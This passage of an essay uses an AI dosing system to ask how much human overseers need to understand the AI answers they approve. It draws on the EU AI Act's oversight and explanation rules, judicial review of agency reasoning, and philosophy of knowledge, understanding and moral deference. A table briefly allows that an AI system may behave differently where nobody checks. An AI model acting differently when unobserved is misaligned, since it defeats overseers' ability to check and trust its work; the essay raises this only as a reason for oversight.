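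The rules don't apply to systems already in use before these dates unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI, so organisations no longer have to guarantee that anyone has a particular level of knowledge. The practical requirements of Article 14 will depend partly on technical standards. The standard on human oversight was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

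The Act comes closer to requiring reasons where it protects the people affected. Under Article 86 (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), a person seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This covers most of the listed uses but not AI in medical devices as such. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need such explanations to challenge decisions on matters such as credit and insurance. So an organisation may have to give the person reasons that the overseer who approved the decision had no duty to understand.

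Courts have long faced a similar gap, because judges have to review government agencies' decisions about air pollution or drug safety without being experts in either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that American law made this workable by requiring an agency to give reasons based on a record of the evidence. Courts then mostly ask whether those reasons are plausible, not whether the decision is correct. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that even this could be too hard for him, saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

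Caputo, a law professor, distinguishes understanding why an agency decided something from identifying who is responsible for it. A patient who got the wrong dose would want to know both which figures led to 80 mg and whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company is accountable. He also warns that procedures pile up. One recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change a single number, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. When reviewers only confirm that the paperwork exists, reasons no longer do much to hold anyone to account.

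He thinks AI could make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine, but the agency's AI systems would need review too. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and that significant updates require new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Under these proposals, as under Article 14, overseers would learn more about how well a system performs than about why it gave a particular answer.

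Some courts require reasons even for a single number. In 1980, New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. An answer of "80 mg" with no explanation would not meet that requirement.

In Virginia, a risk score led to a box on the judge's cover sheet recommending an alternative to prison for some people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges could follow the recommendation or impose a prison term within the sentencing guidelines. Both choices complied with the guidelines, and neither required reasons. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2024 that, among defendants with the same score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than White defendants. The pattern was visible only in statistics covering many cases. Lumbroso, who discusses the study, cautions that it doesn't show that written reasons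 would have narrowed the gap. People who have to justify a decision after making it, to an audience whose views they know, may only rationalise it.

A doctor could meet a duty to give reasons by reading the tree's record aloud. But they would struggle if the patient then asked why the dose isn't 50 mg, or whether stopping their other tablets would change it. How much the doctor needs to understand therefore depends on what follow-up questions others are entitled to ask.

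### Which task needs which understanding

| Task | Reasons for this answer | Method of decomposition | Workings of the model | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the dose | Not needed if a good check covers this patient | Enough to know what the check would miss | Needed if the system may behave differently where nobody checks | Enough to know what the dose should achieve |
| Find and repair an error | Needed, to test each figure | Needed, to notice that nobody asked about other drugs | Needed once distillation has removed the tree | Enough to recognise the result as an error |
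| Choose what to do next | Enough to see what each option would do to the patient | Needed where the method contains a value judgment, such as aiming for a steady average | Enough to know what the system can and can't do | Needed in full |
| Account to others | Needed, well enough to answer follow-up questions | Needed if someone asks what the tree left out | Tested performance and known limits | Needed, to defend the balance of risks |

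No single person has to meet every requirement in the table. In the hospital, a nurse might notice the high drug level, a pharmacist might trace it to the second drug, a developer might add the missing question to the tree, and a doctor might explain the change to the patient. Like the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example, they can do together what none of them could do alone. But fixing the tree depends on someone who could have asked about other drugs without its help, and a hospital that leaves every dose to the tree may in time have no such person. It also depends on the nurse's report reaching the pharmacist. If the nurse only lowers this patient's dose to 60 mg, the next patient who takes both drugs will get too much.

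## What understanding is worth where deference would be safe

A hospital needs people who understand its dosing tree because the tree makes mistakes. Suppose it stopped making them, and everyone had good grounds to believe this. Every dose and the figures behind it would be right, and an overseer could get the dose for another patient by asking. Nobody would need to understand a dose to catch an error. An overseer who understood nothing might still lack something worth having, and philosophers have looked for it in cases like this, where the answer is already correct.

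### The road to Larissa and the coffee machine

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is better than true belief, since a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato's solution is that knowledge is tethered, and so harder to lose. A traveller with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back if the road seems at first to go in the wrong direction.

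An overseer who guessed "80 mg" might waver in the same way if a colleague said the dose looked low. The reasons for the dose would steady them, but so would the tree's record. Plato's solution therefore gives a reason to prefer either understanding or well-founded deference to a guess, but no reason to prefer one of them to the other.

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski uses the puzzle to argue against reliabilism, which explains knowledge as true belief from a reliable source. A cup of espresso from a reliable machine is no better than one that tastes the same from an unreliable machine. The machine's reliability matters only because espresso is good, and a tap that drips reliably is no better for being reliable. Likewise, a reliable source does not make a true belief any better. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of the truth swamps any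 value the source might add.

Zagzebski thinks we should treat believing as something a person does, and that it is a mistake to treat a belief as something that comes out of a person as coffee comes out of a machine. Just as an act can be better because of its motive, a belief can be better because it came from love of truth. The person then deserves credit for getting the truth.

The coffee argument compares two cups already known to be good, but an overseer has not yet tasted the cup in front of them. If one machine makes good coffee 99% of the time and another 60%, a cup from the first is clearly the better choice. Once an answer is known to be right, the reliability of the system that produced it no longer affects the probability that it is right. The overseer doesn't know this yet, so they have to act on the probability given the system, which is 0.99 for one and 0.6 for the other.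 Over 1,000 patients, that means about 10 wrong doses from the first system and 400 from the second.

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis found a related difficulty in the argument itself. If reliability adds nothing to a true belief because the belief is already true, then by the same reasoning it adds nothing to a false belief, because the belief is already false. Every belief is either true or false, so reliability would never be worth anything. Other philosophers have criticised this reply, but it fits the overseer well, since reliability is useful to people who can't yet tell which beliefs are true. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson add that a reliable coffee machine is worth having even after it has made a good cup, because the next one will probably be good too.

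These replies explain why an overseer should care about reliability, but not why an overseer who already receives reliable answers should want to understand them.

### Kvanvig and Pritchard on what understanding adds

Kvanvig accepts that theories like Zagzebski's can explain why knowledge is better than true belief, but he sets them the harder test of explaining why it is better than everything that falls short of it. Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Philosophers exclude such cases by adding a condition to the definition of knowledge that rules out luck. Kvanvig thinks this condition is ad hoc and has no value of its own, so he concludes that knowledge is worth no more than justified true belief.

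He thinks understanding passes the test. An overseer might correctly and with good reason believe every figure behind the 80 mg dose, but not see how the figures fit together. That overseer would lack something most people would want, and it is what separates understanding from a list of facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about both halves of this argument. An ugly definition doesn't show that the thing it defines is worthless. Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig compares a person who understands a whole subject with a person who knows single facts. She argues that knowing a subject also involves seeing how its parts fit together, so a fair comparison shows no difference in value. Brogaard may be right about the word "know", but then the overseer with the unconnected figures doesn't know the subject, and still lacks what Kvanvig says they lack.

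Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, also holds that understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks. He explains it by achievement:

1. An achievement is a success that is due to a person's ability, and that either overcame a significant obstacle or took significant skill.
2. Achievements are worth having for their own sake. Given a choice between merely succeeding and succeeding through one's own ability, with no practical difference between them, people would prefer the second.
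3. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.
4. So understanding why something is so is worth having for its own sake.

Knowledge often involves no achievement. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor then knows where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. An overseer who accepts the answer "80 mg" from a tree is in the visitor's position.

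Pritchard also argues that understanding is the proper goal of inquiry, which is why the person in his example of the tides keeps asking questions. Alan Millar and Christoph Kelp disagree, though perhaps not by much, since according to *Understanding and veritism* they take the goal to be a type of knowledge that supports understanding. Whether a reliable answer is enough for an overseer depends on what they were asking. "80 mg" answers the question of what to give the patient but not why, and a busy hospital may have no reason to spend time on the second question.

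### Understanding that comes easily

The third step of Pritchard's argument is the weakest. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, objects that some understanding takes no significant ability, as when the explanation is rudimentary or the causal connection is very simple. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, compare understanding why an unplugged tumble dryer has stopped with understanding why M-theory in physics requires eleven dimensions instead of the ten in string theories. Anyone could manage the first, but the second would be a considerable feat.

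Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, adds some everyday cases. A man sees slugs on his failing lettuces and understands at once why they are failing. He sees his son knock over a glass and understands, without having to work it out, why there is milk on the floor. In a third case, his son tells him about the slugs. The father now understands, but his son did the work. Pritchard could answer that all three cases take significant ability. But he doesn't count very easy successes as achievements, and any standard low enough to include the spilled milk would include those too.

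Grimm wonders whether Pritchard might be right about a smaller claim. When a fire chief explains a fire, the chief deserves the credit for the explanation being true, but the hearer seems to deserve the credit for grasping it. Yet the credit for grasping it can also belong to someone else. In the *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy through a geometrical proof one question at a time, and the boy's grasp of it owes more to Socrates than to the boy. If a tree led an overseer through the dose with well-chosen questions, the overseer's grasp of it would likewise owe more to the tree than to the overseer.

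Carter and Gordon conclude that the special value belongs to a rich understanding of a whole subject. They compare a novice fire officer who is not very bright with a leading scientist who studies reactions that give off heat. Both understand that faulty wiring burned down a house. The novice can say little more, while the scientist can answer a wide range of what-if questions and see where a new fact fits. Understanding why one thing happened seems valuable to the extent that it rests on this broader understanding.

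If that is right, an overseer shouldn't try to understand every dose. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 doses would take about 167 hours, and many of the explanations would repeat the same two or three ideas. An overseer who spent that time learning how bodies get rid of drugs would gain more of what Carter and Gordon value, and would understand most of the doses at a glance.

Whiting's other objection would apply even if understanding always took hard work. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about, so the fact that understanding is an achievement can explain only why it is good to *reach* it, not why it is good to have it. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but that doesn't make sitting on the summit one. Making the world's largest rubber-band ball might also be an achievement, even if the ball is worthless and there is no value in being the person who once made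 it.

A defender of the achievement view could point out that people value some things for their own sake because of their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy. The example shows that history can matter, but not that it matters to the value of understanding. Somebody who woke up one morning with a pharmacologist's grasp of the subject, without having earned it, would miss the satisfaction of earning it but little else. People seem to want understanding mostly for what it lets them see.

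### For its own sake, or for its uses

Grimm asks whether every piece of understanding is worth more than the matching piece of knowledge. If understanding is itself a kind of knowledge, that is like asking why jogging is better than exercise. The question then has to be whether understanding is worth more than knowing that a statement is true, for example that the dose is low because the kidneys are weak. Achievement can't explain why understanding would be worth more, since knowing a fact can also be an achievement, as when a detective works for months just to learn who committed a murder.

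Grimm's own answer is that the mind of someone who understands reflects the world more deeply. He illustrates this with a Lewis Carroll story in which Achilles tries to persuade a Tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The Tortoise accepts the premises, and also accepts that if they are true, the conclusion must be. Achilles writes that down in his notebook as another premise, and then adds another. The notebook fills with truths, but the Tortoise never sees that the conclusion follows. Grimm thinks a mind like that notebook matches the world only on the surface, while a person who sees the connection has taken in some of the world's structure. If a deeper match is better, then understanding is always better than the corresponding knowledge, even about a feather.

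Grimm admits that there is more reason to doubt that a deeper match is better in itself than to doubt that understanding is useful. Understanding is useful because someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can predict what will happen and sometimes control it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* treats the practical value of goods like understanding as fairly uncontroversial, and gives the example of farmers whose understanding of the year's weather helps them plant at the right time.

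A perfectly reliable tree could serve most of these uses, since it could predict what would happen to the patient and recommend what to do about it. An overseer who understood would still have a modest advantage when the network was down or when a patient wanted an answer in the middle of a conversation. But the main practical reason for overseers in the hospital to understand the answers is that the tree might be wrong or leave something out.

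Understanding also has value for its own sake. Wayne Riggs holds that any understanding, even of a trivial subject, adds something to a person's intellectual life, whereas nobody naturally wants to know the 589th name in the 1971 Dallas phone book. But an overseer acts on behalf of patients, who gain nothing from the overseer's richer intellectual life. It would be wrong to delay a patient's 80 mg dose so that the overseer could enjoy the explanation. The overseer's reason to want understanding is therefore personal and doesn't come from the job.

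### Deferring about right and wrong

Many people think that more is at stake on moral questions. It isn't strange to believe a stranger who says the next train leaves at 4:15. But many people find it odd to decide that eating meat is wrong purely because a friend says so, without being able to offer any reason, even if the friend is right and has good judgment.

Hills's explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people want understanding on moral questions, not just knowledge. If she is right that telling can't pass on understanding, a person who defers doesn't get what they should have been looking for. In her view, someone who tells a patient the truth because an adviser said to does the right thing, but someone who sees that the patient is entitled to it does it for the right reason and can justify it to others. Laura Callahan gives a different reason why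 telling can't pass on understanding. She thinks understanding includes emotional responses, such as being troubled by an animal's suffering, which a person can't acquire by taking somebody's word.

Sliwa replied in 2012 that moral deference is no worse than any other kind. People ask friends for moral advice all the time, and often should, for example when they suspect that their own interests are biasing their judgment. She thinks the cases where deference seems odd are odd for other reasons, such as the question being highly controversial. David Enoch went further in 2014 and argued that deferring can be a duty. If a government asks a citizen to support a war, and the citizen knows that a friend judges such matters better, the citizen would expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged by following their own opinion instead of the friend's.

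Hills's explanation can still be right despite these replies if she claims only that something is missing when a person defers. That person may know what is right, which is much better than acting on a mistake, and can still look for the reasons afterwards. But this narrower claim gives people a reason to want more than the verdict, not a reason to ignore a verdict they know to be correct.

Another possible explanation is that people can't tell who the moral experts are. Anyone can check a timetable against the trains, but Sarah McGrath has pointed out that there is no similar way to check moral advisers against the moral facts. In 2014, Robert Howell separated this explanation from Hills's by imagining an app, Google Morals, that gives correct answers to moral questions. If the difficulty of finding experts were the whole problem, nobody should mind relying on an app they knew to be right.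 Howell thinks something would still be wrong, because users' moral beliefs might have little connection with their feelings, motives and other beliefs, and relying on the app could keep them from becoming better people.

A decomposition tree that answered moral questions would be much like this app. Suppose a city asks one for a transit plan, and the tree concludes that residents ought to want quiet streets more than short journeys. Suppose also that this conclusion is true. That is a much bigger assumption than it was for doses, because nobody has 300 checked answers to questions of this kind.

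A patient benefits from a correct answer about the dose whether or not anyone understands it, but a correct verdict about what to want doesn't by itself make anyone want it. A resident can accept on trust the tree's verdict that they ought to prefer quiet and still prefer to get home sooner. The city can build the plan, but its residents would then live in a place designed for preferences they don't have. They could come to have those preferences only by living there or by being moved by the reasons.

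HCH aims at what a person would conclude after a great deal of thought. That isn't the same as what they ought to want, because a person can think for a long time and reach a bad conclusion. If the tree reports only what a resident would conclude, the resident can partly test its answer by working through the reasons and seeing whether they are convincing. A resident who is not convinced has some evidence that the tree has misjudged them, although they may simply not have thought for long enough.

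Enoch's argument suggests that deferring is most defensible when a mistake would harm other people. If the plan would put dangerous traffic beside a school, the council should follow a reliable verdict against it, even if no councillor grasps every reason. The case for deferring is weaker when the verdict concerns how a person should live their own life, because someone who follows it without seeing the point gets a life that may be better by a standard they don't share.

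### Inheriting answers without reasons

One person who defers can ask somebody else for the reasons, but if everyone defers for several generations, there may be nobody left to ask. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that an opinion people never discuss, however true it is, becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". People who hold an opinion this way can't defend it against a bad argument, and in time they may forget what it meant.

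The history of scurvy shows how people can lose a correct answer because they don't know why it is correct. In 1795 the British navy began to issue lemon juice, which prevents the disease. Many doctors thought the acid prevented it, and nobody could say which changes to the remedy would matter. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less of the then-unknown vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors noticed. When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, some doctors stopped believing in the juice and blamed tainted meat.

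A perfectly reliable tree would have prevented this if anybody had asked it whether limes would work. People who don't know the reason for a rule may not realise that they are changing anything that matters, so they may not ask. But this is a reason to consult the tree often rather than to have everyone learn chemistry.

The usual answer to Mill's worry is that people have always divided the work of understanding. Few people can find a square root by hand, and society has not suffered. Even the physicists in Hardwig's example relied on one another for most of what they published. Mill considered the suggestion that only a few people need to know the reasons. He replied that those few must still hear the objections, and that objectors must have a chance to say why an answer fails.

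A society of deferrers might differ from the present one in the way described in that reply. Today somebody understands each piece of knowledge, argues about it with rivals and trains a successor. When answers come from a distilled model, the reasons for them may not exist in any readable form, and a profession that never has to work anything out has little need to train anyone. The studies of people who practised with AI help suggest how quickly individuals may fail to acquire a skill, although none of them followed a profession over decades.

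If the answers stayed correct forever, whether people understood them would matter only to those who value understanding for its own sake. But the evidence that the answers are correct comes from people checking them, which requires someone who can work out the right dose without the tree. At ten minutes each, 300 checks a year would take about 50 hours. A few pharmacists could do this, and they would preserve the ability to question the tree's answers on everyone else's behalf.

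No blood test or proof assistant can check a verdict about what people ought to want. The closest thing to a check is a person who has thought about the reasons for it and can say what is wrong with them. A generation that had taken all such verdicts on trust would have few of these people, and no good way to find out whether its trust was still justified.
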